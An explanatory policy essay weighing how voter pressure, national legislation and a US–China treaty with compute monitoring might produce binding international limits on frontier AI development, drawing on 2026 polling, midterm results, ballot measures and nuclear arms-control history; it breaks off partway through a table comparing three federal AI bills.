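# Can elections and treaties produce binding international control of advanced AI?

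## What a binding regime for advanced AI would be, and what has to happen first

International control of advanced AI would mean that governments agree to limit how anyone on their territory, including the state, develops frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Most advocates of control worry about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks and that its makers might be unable to control. Some advocates want to ban building it, while others would accept slower development under supervision. In either case, the rules and the bodies that run, check and enforce them would form a regime, as the rules and inspectors for nuclear material already do.

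Success would require a treaty in force that binds at least the United States and China, limits how developers build frontier AI, and includes ways to check compliance and enforce the limits. Those two countries are the minimum because a treaty among all the others would leave out almost all frontier training. In *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, Poleg added up the estimated compute (the number of arithmetic operations) used to train the models in a database kept by the research group Epoch AI. As of August 2026, the United States and China accounted for almost all the frontier training in that database.

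"Binding" has a fairly exact meaning. Under the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), the treaty about treaties, a treaty is a written agreement between states that international law governs, whatever its title. The parties must perform it in good faith and cannot plead their own domestic law as an excuse. Most declarations are another matter. Governments often pick that word deliberately, according to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, to show that they are stating aspirations and taking on no duty, as they did at Rio in 1992. (The label doesn't settle it. The 1984 Joint Declaration of Britain and China on Hong Kong is a treaty in the full sense.)

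A company's pledge creates no duty for any state, and the company can drop it when a rival pulls ahead. Rules on the use of AI can be binding without limiting its development. A treaty against AI-written propaganda, for example, would leave a laboratory free to train any model.

As of December 2026, no treaty meets the standard. Governments have signed declarations on AI, and some have signed a convention on its use, but they have signed nothing that limits how the United States and China develop frontier models. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) names a former US national security adviser, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and Steve Bannon, once an adviser to President Trump, as supporters of a prohibition. Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, also cites more than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers who want binding limits.

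### How states make a treaty

Treaty talks start with a mandate, which is a decision, often by the UN General Assembly, that names a subject and a conference or body to negotiate on it. The delegates negotiate a text and then adopt it, which fixes the wording but does not bind any state. By default, adoption requires the consent of every state that helped draft the text, or a two-thirds vote if the drafting happens at an international conference.

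When a treaty requires ratification, a state consents to be bound only when it ratifies. By signing, the state shows that it is willing to continue the process and takes on a duty not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose in the meantime. It can end that duty by making clear that it does not intend to join. The gap between signing and ratifying exists so that governments can win approval at home and pass the laws the treaty requires.

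The treaty becomes binding when it enters into force. Drafters usually set the number of ratifications this requires, and they can also require that certain states be among them. If an AI treaty could take effect only after both the United States and China ratified it, neither would risk limiting its AI development alone, but either could block the treaty. States that stay out are not bound, because a treaty creates no obligations for a state without its consent.

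Amending a treaty takes much the same procedure as making one, unless the text provides a quicker one, and by default an amendment does not bind a party that refuses it. This matters for AI because a treaty that specified a fixed amount of computing power would probably need a new figure within a few years. One way around this, described in the United Nations guide, is to agree on a general framework first and add specific duties in a protocol, as states did for the ozone layer with a convention in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol in 1987.

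The Vienna Convention's own history shows how long an adopted treaty can take to enter into force. The General Assembly called the conference in resolutions of December 1966 and December 1967. Delegates met for about fifteen weeks in all, over the springs of 1968 and 1969, and adopted the text on 22 May 1969. It entered into force more than ten years later, on 27 January 1980. A companion convention of 1986, on treaties with international organisations, was still not in force when the United Nations published its guide in 1999. Governments were in no hurry over the law of treaties, though, and might move much faster if they felt threatened.

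### Why most proposals aim at chips

A treaty can only limit what its parties can find. The hardware for training a frontier model is, for now, hard to copy or hide, unlike software and ideas. Training a model means running huge amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers a little at a time, which takes so much arithmetic that thousands of specialised chips have to share the work. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes the facilities that house these chips as warehouses that draw as much power as small cities.

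The usual unit of AI computing capacity is the H100-equivalent, the peak performance of one Nvidia H100 chip. In September 2024 the largest AI data centre had about 100,000 H100-equivalents. By late May 2026 the largest had about 760,000, and Epoch AI calculates that the record has doubled every seven months. Data centres this large show up in satellite images and permit applications, which Epoch AI uses to track them.

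The supply of chips is narrow as well. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the most advanced ones, as Miotti points out. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, can build, and most of the leading chip designs are Nvidia's. China's own producer, Huawei, is much smaller. Its data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. AI chips also need fast memory. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of it as China will be able to supply in 2028, the company's chip output that year would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

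Chips are therefore similar to enriched uranium, in that they are a scarce physical input that inspectors could count. The comparison is useful but imperfect. Weapons-grade uranium has few uses besides weapons, whereas most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. The same kinds of chips also run finished models for customers, so an inspector who knows where the chips are would still have to find out what they are being used for.

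Outside observers see only part of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's database of 86 sites covers an estimated 44% of it. Companies can also use chips outside their home country. One site planned in the United Arab Emirates for OpenAI would hold about two million H100-equivalents by 2028, so a treaty between two states would have to cover sites in other countries.

The largest sites keep growing, which makes the frontier easier to see, but better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed to reach any given level of ability. A regime that tried to hold AI at a fixed level would therefore have to track smaller and smaller amounts of computing power. Miotti, who wants the treaty, concedes that within a few years the resources needed for superintelligence could become too small to monitor, and gives this as the reason for acting quickly.

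### Law, politics and the doubters

In April 2026, after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that such attacks are useless as well as wrong. Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, believes that a machine vastly smarter than humanity would kill everyone if it were built with present knowledge. If so, stopping one company or executive achieves nothing, because the others carry on. Only a rule that covers everybody would help, enforced by states, with penalties that people can predict and so avoid. He had already called for multinational agreements and the tracking of every AI chip sold in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), and wrote there that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

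Yudkowsky uses the history of nuclear weapons to answer the charge that a ban on superintelligence would need a world tyranny. Some people in the 1940s and 1950s thought that only a global dictatorship could stop every country from acquiring nuclear weapons. The weapons spread far more slowly than the pessimists forecast, and ordinary people never had to take daily orders from nuclear inspectors. He argues that a ban on superintelligence would likewise impose very little on anyone who isn't spending billions on an illegal data centre.

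The argument assumes that the danger is real and extreme, that heads of government can come to believe this in time, and that large clusters of chips will remain detectable. It depends most on the second assumption. Leaders would have to be convinced of the danger without having seen a superintelligence, whereas those who negotiated over nuclear weapons had seen what happened at Hiroshima.

In *Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction*, Kuperman (2026) is less sure than Yudkowsky that AI will cause extinction, but argues that anyone who accepts Yudkowsky's conclusion needs an electoral movement to win over political leaders. He points out that Congress regularly fails to enact even popular policies when its members' seats don't depend on them. Majorities of Americans have supported legal marijuana since 2013, but it remains illegal under federal law. More Americans have opposed than supported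 the embargo on Cuba since 1999, but it remains in place. The AI industry also has a rich lobby that is already spending on elections.

These cases show that favourable polls are not enough. They are weaker evidence that a movement would be enough, because marijuana campaigners organised and won in state after state without persuading Congress. Kuperman is not proposing a mass movement either. *Draft Moskovitz* calls a successful grassroots campaign on AI safety implausible because such campaigns take too long (women's suffrage in the United States took over seventy years), and proposes running Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, for president. A commenter on the later essay argued, using made-up odds, that a 10% chance of persuading whichever ordinary candidate wins would be worth more than a 1% chance of electing an ideal one. Kuperman replied that people could pursue both, and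 that politicians won't listen until they see that voters care.

The larger gap in Kuperman's argument is China. Kuperman assumes that American elections will decide the matter, but they put no pressure on the Chinese government.

Other people who fear superintelligence think a treaty would fail or do harm. They argue that powerful states ignore international law when it suits them. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb. Ukraine gave up the nuclear warheads on its soil in return for written assurances signed in 1994, and Russia, one of the signatories, later invaded. The incentives also look worse than they did for nuclear weapons. Both superpowers expected to lose a nuclear war, whereas a government that expects the first superintelligence to bring lasting dominance has a strong reason to cheat. A treaty might also stop only the careful developers. The Soviet Union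 ran a vast secret biological weapons programme for well over a decade after the convention banning such weapons took effect in 1975.

Two of these examples are weaker evidence than they seem. The assurances to Ukraine had no serious means of enforcement, and the biological weapons convention has no inspectors, so they are evidence against a kind of treaty that would not count as success for AI. North Korea is stronger evidence because the Non-Proliferation Treaty did have inspectors, though North Korea's first nuclear test came 21 years after it joined in 1985. The argument about incentives seems the strongest, but it assumes that leaders will keep believing somebody can win the race. If they came to think that an uncontrollable system would destroy its builder too, most of their reason to cheat would disappear.

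Many people would not accept the danger as a starting premise. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* treats those who fear extinction as one of several factions that want to cripple AI through "weaponized regulation". It also criticizes the term "artificial general intelligence" for covering anything from a nearly omniscient computer to a chatbot that rarely makes things up. A treaty would need a more precise definition of what it bans. Others grant some risk but oppose a regime because they expect it to delay medical and economic gains, or because they trust governments with this power even less than they trust companies.

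### The steps

A regime would require roughly the following steps, some of which can overlap. The first is the most open to dispute, since governments have concluded arms treaties that were not the deciding issue in any election.

1. Enough voters come to support limits on AI, and to care about them when they vote, that politicians have to respond.
2. The countries where the developers are, above all the United States, pass national laws that limit them.
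3. The United States and China find terms that both prefer to an open race.
4. Governments choose a forum for the negotiations and decide how many states to bring in.
5. Negotiators write limits that are precise enough to apply, along with the means of checking them.
6. The parties pay for the regime and agree on what will make violations costly.
7. The states that matter ratify the treaty, and it enters into force.
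8. Governments keep the limits in place for years, through changes of leadership and advances in technology, until the conditions for relaxing them are met.

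## Winning voters who will support limits on AI

Politicians have to consider an issue's salience, which is how much it weighs in a voter's choice, as well as its support. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 70% of voters want limits on AI and one in a hundred of them would switch candidates over the issue. A member of Congress who opposes limits then loses 0.7% of the vote. If the industry's advertising can move 1% of voters the other way, that member does better by siding with the industry, even though most voters want limits.

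Organisations make an issue more salient by telling supporters how their representatives voted, finding candidates to run against those representatives, and paying for advertising. The strongest signal is probably a politician who visibly loses over the issue, because every other politician then revises their estimate of how much voters care about it. Without this pressure, even a product known to kill people can stay legal for decades. *Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction* gives the example of asbestos. Congress gave the Environmental Protection Agency full authority over it only in 2016, and the agency banned chrysotile, a type that causes cancer, in 2024.

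### What people tell pollsters

Most Americans want AI development slowed or stopped, and more prefer slowing it than stopping it. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University offered a national sample of adults four options for what American AI companies should do. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 47% chose to slow down and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Egyptian report on the same poll, adds that 14% preferred the current pace and 5% wanted to go faster. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), on a separate poll that month, also states in its headline that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

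Other pollsters got much more support for a halt by asking differently. Politico asked people to choose between a pause on more advanced models and continued development, and 48% chose the pause while 31% chose to continue, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports that 68% were in favour and 25% against.

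In polls taken within one month, support for stopping ranged from 30% to 68%. Some of the gap comes from polling different groups, but most of it probably comes from whether respondents could choose "slow down". The 30% figure seems the better guide to a real campaign, since opponents of a ban will offer voters something milder.

Campaigners' own polls need the same care. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants a ban, surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. The 64% it reported combines people who wanted no superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable with people who wanted none ever. A year later, just before the midterm elections, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported a survey in which over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligence.

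The fear behind these answers is widespread, but it is often fear of how people will use AI. Quinnipiac found that 73% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. When it asked which worried them more, 52% named people using AI to do harm and 33% named AI agents acting on their own. In October 2026, the Associated Press and the research centre NORC found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast. About three-quarters of Democrats held this view, compared with only about half of Republicans, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

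All of these questions are about what America or its companies should do. Pollsters have asked much less about a treaty, which would bind China too. In the nearest evidence, El Balad reports that 69% of respondents told Quinnipiac it was important to keep competing with China on AI, and 81% said safety should come before staying ahead. Voters who hold both views might prefer a treaty to a limit on American companies alone, but that is a guess until pollsters ask them. The question would have to mention foreign inspectors in American data centres.

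Opinion outside the United States is mixed. In January 2025 YouGov polled 2,344 British adults for Miotti's group, ControlAI, and 60% favoured outlawing the development of AI smarter than humans. In a Pew Research Center poll of 25 countries that year, 34% of adults in the median country were more concerned than excited about AI, with shares ranging from 16% in South Korea to 50% in the United States and Italy. In China, Ipsos found in 2024 that 83% of respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos's Chinese respondents are more urban and better educated than the country as a whole. The Ipsos figures suggest that Chinese leaders face little public pressure to limit AI.

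### Whether AI decides votes

In November 2026 Americans voted in midterm elections, which fall halfway through a president's term. Democrats won both houses of Congress, with 256 seats in the House and 55 in the Senate by the count in WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026). The law firm describes AI as a newly prominent issue on which candidates of both parties campaigned. How prominent it was for voters depends heavily on how the pollster asked. Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) and Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, between them give these results:

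| Pollster | What respondents did | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll | Rated AI and data centres as a factor in their vote for Congress | 56% "crucial" or "major" | Lundry |
| AP Voter Poll | Rated AI data centres as a factor | About 25% "crucial" | Lundry |
| TrueDot, paid by OpenAI | Named the most important of 15 issues | 3% for data centres, 14th place | Lundry |
| New York Times/Siena | Named the most important issue | Under 1% | Cato Institute |
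| Gallup | Ranked 11 issues | 10th place | Cato Institute |
| Cygnal, a Republican firm | Said what drove their vote | 1%, last place | Mills |

When people rate issues one at a time, they tend to rate them all as important. In the NBC poll, 90% also called government corruption a crucial or major factor, and 89% said the same of the cost of living.

TrueDot measured this generosity directly, in a survey of 1,952 registered voters five days before the election. It asked a random half how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced them at all, and asked "how much" only if they said yes. Only 33% of this half said they had been influenced. OpenAI had an interest in a low number, but it is hard to see how a sponsor could rig a gap between two random halves of the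 same sample.

Commentators are divided in the same way as the polls. The headline of Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) rests on the exit-poll majority. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats win. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, disagrees, arguing that AI decided some local races and ballot measures but not most people's votes.

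*Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (The Conversation, 2026) is the best attempt to answer this from survey data. It reports an August poll of 1,000 adults. Among people who opposed data centres in their community, 48% planned to vote for the Democrat in their House race and 25% for the Republican. Opposition was still linked to voting plans after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. But voters often adopt the positions of a party they have already chosen, and one survey can't show which came first. Hashim's reading fits more of the evidence.

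Politicians may not read it that way, and their reading matters more for what Congress does next. At an October panel covered in Broadband Breakfast's *Midterms Could Change the Politics of AI* (2026), the former telecoms official Blair Levin said everyone in politics would conclude that the revolt against AI and data centres was real if Sherrod Brown won Ohio's Senate seat and Governor Greg Abbott lost in Texas. Brown won by about five points with advertisements that called the incumbent "the face of data centers in Ohio". Abbott had welcomed data centres, and although he froze new grid connections for them in August, he lost to a challenger who promised to halt approvals.

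### Data centres on the ballot

Voters in ten states also decided on local measures about data centres. Lundry, who built a website to track them, counts 47 measures and 46 wins for the side favouring restrictions. The usual count, from Ballotpedia, is 40 wins out of 41. The median vote for restriction was about 77%. Voters opposed data centres in both Republican and Democratic areas, often going against their own councils. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80% voted to overturn rezonings for a project that the developer had reportedly already dropped.

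The margins were widest where the question was most concrete. Advisory votes that asked roughly whether residents wanted data centres averaged 81% against. Procedural rules that never mentioned data centres averaged only 51%, and the one defeat, in Harwood, North Dakota, was a rule of that kind. A treaty on compute thresholds is much more abstract than a data centre next door, so the large margins probably overstate how strongly the same voters would support one.

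According to Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), citizens rather than officials started more than half of the measures, and a campaign group estimates that the industry and its allies outspent them by about 100 to 1. Ohio had more measures than any other state, partly because a statewide coalition helped more than a dozen towns draft the wording. WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) reports that the coalition is now collecting signatures to put a ban in the state constitution.

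The measures do little to limit frontier AI. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports that many apply only above a threshold, often 25 megawatts, or for a fixed time such as 180 days, and that state law often protects projects that already have approval. A frontier training site far exceeds that threshold, but a developer can build in the next county or abroad. The Cato Institute points to a $15 billion Google expansion in Malaysia. The voters' reasons also differ from those of people who fear superintelligence. When TrueDot asked what worried voters most about data centres, 23% said electricity bills and 15% said harms from AI. The 47 measures together drew only roughly 260,000 votes.

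### What the campaign money bought

Both sides of the AI debate spent heavily through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, whose backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light federal rules. It copied the cryptocurrency industry's method of punishing one prominent opponent so that other politicians stay quiet.

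The AI industry targeted Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wrote the state's AI safety law and was running for Congress. At first the attack backfired. Bores raised $1.2 million on the first day of his campaign, helped by donors who worry about AI safety (Transformer, *The AI midterms have already begun*, 2025). He was far from the front of a crowded field when the attack raised his profile, according to Weigel's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (2025).

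He still lost the Democratic primary in June 2026. Leading the Future had spent $8 million against him, and Public First, a rival group that wants stricter rules, had spent $15 million for him. After the race, OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a further $25 million donation, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026).

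The AI industry had grown cautious by the general election. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) found in federal records that the two largest AI networks had spent $50.7 million on the primaries and then largely stopped. Only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races, as relayed in HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026).

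Most of Leading the Future's money went to candidates in safe seats, who would have won without it. The group spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, with two races still uncalled. Public First spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. In a close race in South Carolina, Republican Senator Darline Graham lost despite more than $4 million in support from Leading the Future's network. Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024. Hashim calls that the only competitive race Leading the Future entered, but the network also backed losing House candidates in North Carolina and Montana, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

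This is a weak test of whether a candidate can win by promising to limit frontier AI. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Public First also retreated from most general-election contests. The industry's side won the clearest head-to-head fight, over Bores, although many other things decide a Manhattan primary. Public First also isn't campaigning for a ban. Part of its money comes from Anthropic, which builds frontier models, and the winners it helped, such as Scott Wiener of California, want safety laws.

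Still, the fear that the industry hoped to create has mostly gone. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told reporters that members of Congress would now be more afraid of opposing voters than of the industry's money. But even a weakened lobby has an advantage, because blocking a law takes fewer votes than passing one.

### The people campaigning for a ban

The movement against superintelligence itself is small but well connected. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, a single sentence calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in".

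More than 700 people had signed by the launch, according to CyberScoop's *Open letter calls for prohibition on superintelligent AI, highlighting growing mainstream concern*. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI research, as well as Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, national security adviser under President Obama. In CBS News' *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban, for now*, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said the aim was to stigmatise the race until the US government steps in. His group's 2023 letter had not persuaded any major company to pause.

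Bannon and Rice signed the same one-sentence statement, but getting them to agree on a treaty would be harder. The statement doesn't mention China, inspectors or any compute threshold, and one signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, wrote that it was only a demand for adequate safety measures, not a ban in the usual sense. Still, the coalition has lasted. In September 2026, Sanders and Bannon headlined a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington.

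Other groups differ on whom to persuade. ControlAI focuses mainly on officials, briefing lawmakers and asking them to publicly support binding limits. PauseAI, a volunteer network that began in the Netherlands in 2023, holds street protests and wants a treaty to pause frontier AI development. Kuperman aims to reach voters with his plan to draft Moskovitz for president.

Supporters of mass campaigning argue that persuading officials has already been tried. AI safety advocates proposed a fairly mild bill in California in 2024, the large companies fought it, and the governor vetoed it. If even a mild request fails without public pressure, they say, a treaty has no chance. Those who prefer to work on officials reply that mass campaigns are slow, and that one run by amateurs may turn a bipartisan cause into a left-wing one. The numbers so far support the sceptics of mass action, since at one point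 in 2026 only a little over 1,000 people had pledged to join a march on Washington against superintelligence.

Voters who are already angry about AI are concerned about their bills, jobs and data centres, and safety advocates disagree about how closely to work with them. One option is to make a deal with the industry, accepting an override of the states' own AI laws in exchange for a federal safety law. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* argues against this. It says concerns about frontier AI will probably get drowned out in the coming years, so people who hold them will need allies, and betraying those allies now would leave them with none. Leicht, in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, focuses more on timing and sees the months between the midterms and the next primaries as the best time to get something passed.

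Campaigners for limits on AI may be able to form a larger coalition with voters worried about the cost of living. Transformer's *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity* cites research by Blue Rose, a Democratic polling firm, which finds that voters see AI and the cost of living as one threat. But cheaper electricity would satisfy many in that coalition and do nothing about superintelligence.

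### The test-ban movement

The campaign against nuclear testing is the most encouraging precedent because it ended in a treaty. On 1 March 1954, an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll dropped radioactive ash on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one crew member died that September. Within about a year and a half, more than 30 million people in Japan had signed petitions against nuclear weapons.

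Adlai Stevenson, the first politician in the United States to take up the issue, proposed an end to hydrogen bomb tests in his 1956 presidential campaign and lost to Eisenhower in a landslide. Public opinion still shifted, and by 1957 Gallup found that more than 60% of Americans would stop testing if every other country did. Activists founded the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, or SANE, that year, and by the summer of 1958 it had about 130 chapters. In January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition signed by more than 9,000 scientists.

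Fallout was a good issue for campaigners because it reached people's homes. In 1958, scientists and volunteers in St Louis began collecting children's milk teeth to measure strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear tests that settles in bones. They eventually collected about 300,000 teeth. Results published in 1961 showed strontium-90 levels rising in children born during the 1950s.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 while they negotiated. No treaty required them to stop, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. The United States followed two weeks later. That November, women marched in about 60 American cities, and the organisers estimated that 50,000 took part.

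The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 then frightened both Kennedy and Khrushchev, and Norman Cousins, a founder of SANE, carried messages between them. Negotiators finished the text in under two weeks in July 1963, but letters to Congress that summer ran about fifteen to one against the treaty. Kennedy and Cousins organised a campaign for it, and by September a Harris poll found public support at around 80%. The treaty entered into force on 10 October.

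The treaty bans tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It does not ban underground tests, because the two sides could not agree on inspections. The United States carried out more tests after 1963 than it had before. The fallout problem largely went away and the movement shrank, but the arms race continued.

Historians disagree about how much credit the campaigners deserve for the test ban. Lawrence Wittner, in *Resisting the Bomb* (1997), gives them a lot, citing Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, who credited Pauling, SANE and the women's marches with moving the president towards a treaty. Marc Trachtenberg, in *A Constructed Peace* (1999), treats the test ban as part of a superpower settlement over Europe, in which keeping West Germany from getting nuclear weapons mattered a great deal.

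These accounts are partly compatible. The movement can explain why leaders wanted some limit on testing from 1958 onwards, but not why they signed a treaty in 1963, because it had already been strong for five years without getting one. The crisis and the two governments' interests explain the date better.

### The nuclear freeze

The nuclear freeze campaign drew many more people but won less. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an arms researcher, wrote a short appeal for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons at the same time. Three state senate districts in Massachusetts voted for it that November. On 12 June 1982 up to a million people marched in New York, in one of the largest demonstrations in American history. That autumn ten states held referendums on a freeze, and all but Arizona passed it. About 18 million people voted, around seventy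 times as many as voted on data centres in the United States in 2026, and some 60% of them supported the freeze.

Congress followed slowly. The House rejected a freeze resolution by 204 votes to 202 in August 1982. After the midterms brought in more Democrats, it passed one on 4 May 1983, by 278 to 149. The resolution was not binding, and its opponents had weakened it with amendments. Three weeks later the House voted to release money for the MX, a new nuclear missile that the freeze would have stopped. The Senate blocked the resolution in October. Walter Mondale, the Democratic candidate for president in 1984, supported a freeze. Reagan opposed it and won 49 states, and the United States and the Soviet Union never agreed to a freeze.

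Polls throughout the campaign had shown around 70% or more in favour of the freeze. It was another policy that people liked but did not base their votes on, so a member of the House could support both the freeze and the MX missile without losing votes. David Meyer's *A Winter of Discontent* (1990) describes how politicians absorbed the campaign by adopting its language and steering it towards milder arms control.

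The argument over its influence is about what Reagan did later. In December 1987 he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty to destroy all their intermediate-range ground-launched missiles. In *Toward Nuclear Abolition* (2003), Wittner argues that protest in America and Europe pushed Reagan into negotiating. The best evidence is that Reagan first proposed eliminating these missiles in November 1981, when huge crowds in Europe were marching against them, and that some of his officials backed the offer because they expected it to please the public and the Soviets to refuse it.

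Reagan's admirers credit his military build-up instead. Beth Fischer offers a third explanation in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997). She argues that Reagan changed his policy in January 1984, over a year before Gorbachev took office, mainly because a series of nuclear scares the previous autumn had alarmed him. The protesters do seem to have had a real effect by putting forward a proposal that Gorbachev later accepted, but they could not have foreseen a Soviet leader like him, so nobody could have planned a treaty around that effect.

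### How to tell whether a movement can carry a treaty

Both precedents suggest things to watch for in the case of AI, and large crowds are not high on the list.

- **Voters bring the issue up themselves.** When pollsters ask for the single most important issue, AI and data centres get between under 1% and 3%. If that rose to 10% or so and stayed there through a recession or a war, politicians would have to treat it differently.
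- **Politicians change sides, and it costs them if they don't.** This has begun with data centres, in both parties. It has hardly begun with superintelligence, although Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, a possible presidential candidate, spoke of the risk of human extinction after winning re-election in November.
- **The demand is one that a rival government could accept.** "Stop testing if they do" was such a demand, and so was the freeze. "No data centre here" isn't, and the Statement on Superintelligence leaves the question open. A campaign that asked for limits on the United States and China together, with inspections, would be easier to turn into a treaty and harder to dismiss as a gift to China.
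- **Supporters stay after the first concession.** The test-ban movement faded once the fallout stopped. AI companies have already promised the White House that data centres won't raise household electricity bills. If they kept that promise and the opposition melted away, it would have been a movement about electricity.
- **Somebody in power wants the deal.** Kennedy did by 1963, and campaigners supplied him with a messenger and a public that would go along with it. The freeze campaign faced a president who opposed it, and 278 votes in the House made no difference to that.

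## Passing national law where the developers are

A treaty binds governments, but companies do most frontier AI training, so a government that promises to limit that training needs legal power over those companies. Ratifying the treaty doesn't always provide that power. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to review the convictions of 51 Mexican citizens because police had not told them they could contact their consulate. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the Supreme Court agreed that the ruling bound the country under international law, but it let Texas ignore the ruling because Congress had passed no law to carry it out. Texas executed José Medellín, one of the 51, that August.

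Governments can also sign a treaty first and legislate later. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect for the United States in April 1997. Congress passed the implementing law in October 1998, and American companies didn't have to declare their chemical plants until 2000, nearly three years late. A similar delay would be much worse for AI, because if the capacity of the largest AI data centre kept doubling every seven months, it would be about 35 times larger after three years.

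National law may also lead companies to lobby for a treaty. Once a company has to obey a rule at home, it gains if its foreign competitors have to obey it too. People who make this argument usually cite the treaty to protect the ozone layer.

### The aerosol rules of the 1970s

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the propellant in most spray cans, would rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone. Americans used roughly half of the world's CFCs, and about half of that went into spray cans. Shoppers began to avoid them. In 1975 the manufacturer SC Johnson stopped using CFCs, and Oregon passed a ban. In March 1978 federal agencies issued rules that ended nearly all use of CFCs in aerosols by the end of that year, although nobody had yet observed the predicted ozone loss.

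The CFC rules did less to bring about a treaty than the argument suggests. In the mid-1980s the United States, Canada and the Nordic countries, which had banned CFC aerosols, asked everyone else to do the same. The European Community had capped its production capacity and cut aerosol use by 30%, and it proposed a worldwide capacity cap. Each side was proposing what it had already done, and the convention they adopted in 1985 contained no limits.

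American producers didn't campaign to bind their rivals after 1978 either. In 1980 they and their customers founded the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to fight further rules. The Alliance didn't support international limits until September 1986, a year before the Montreal Protocol. By then a lawsuit from environmentalists had forced the Environmental Protection Agency to set a timetable for deciding on new rules, which American companies might have had to bear alone. The lawsuit was only part of the reason for the change, since scientists had also found the ozone hole and substitutes looked more feasible. Still, the threat of new national rules seems to have influenced the companies more than the existing law did.

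The comparison with AI fails in two ways. Spray-can makers could switch to other propellants that were often cheaper, whereas a developer has no substitute for a frontier model. Spray cans also raised no military fears of falling behind a rival. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that Rep. Erin Houchin, a Republican who co-sponsored a federal AI bill, defended it by saying that America should not regulate itself "into falling behind China". She was objecting to a patchwork of state laws, but opponents can use the same argument against any American limit. Companies under a strict law at home might therefore lobby to repeal it before they lobby to extend it abroad. Congress could get around this by writing strict limits that take effect only when China accepts the same ones.

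### Three federal bills

As of early December 2026, no federal statute limits how American companies develop frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals. The start date and emergency orders shown for the FRONTIER Act come from the version introduced in July, which Rep. Lori Trahan has since revised.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
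|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan, a Democrat | Sen. Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Two House Democrats and one Republican |
| Regulator | New one in the Commerce Department | New one in the Commerce Department | New one in the Commerce Department |
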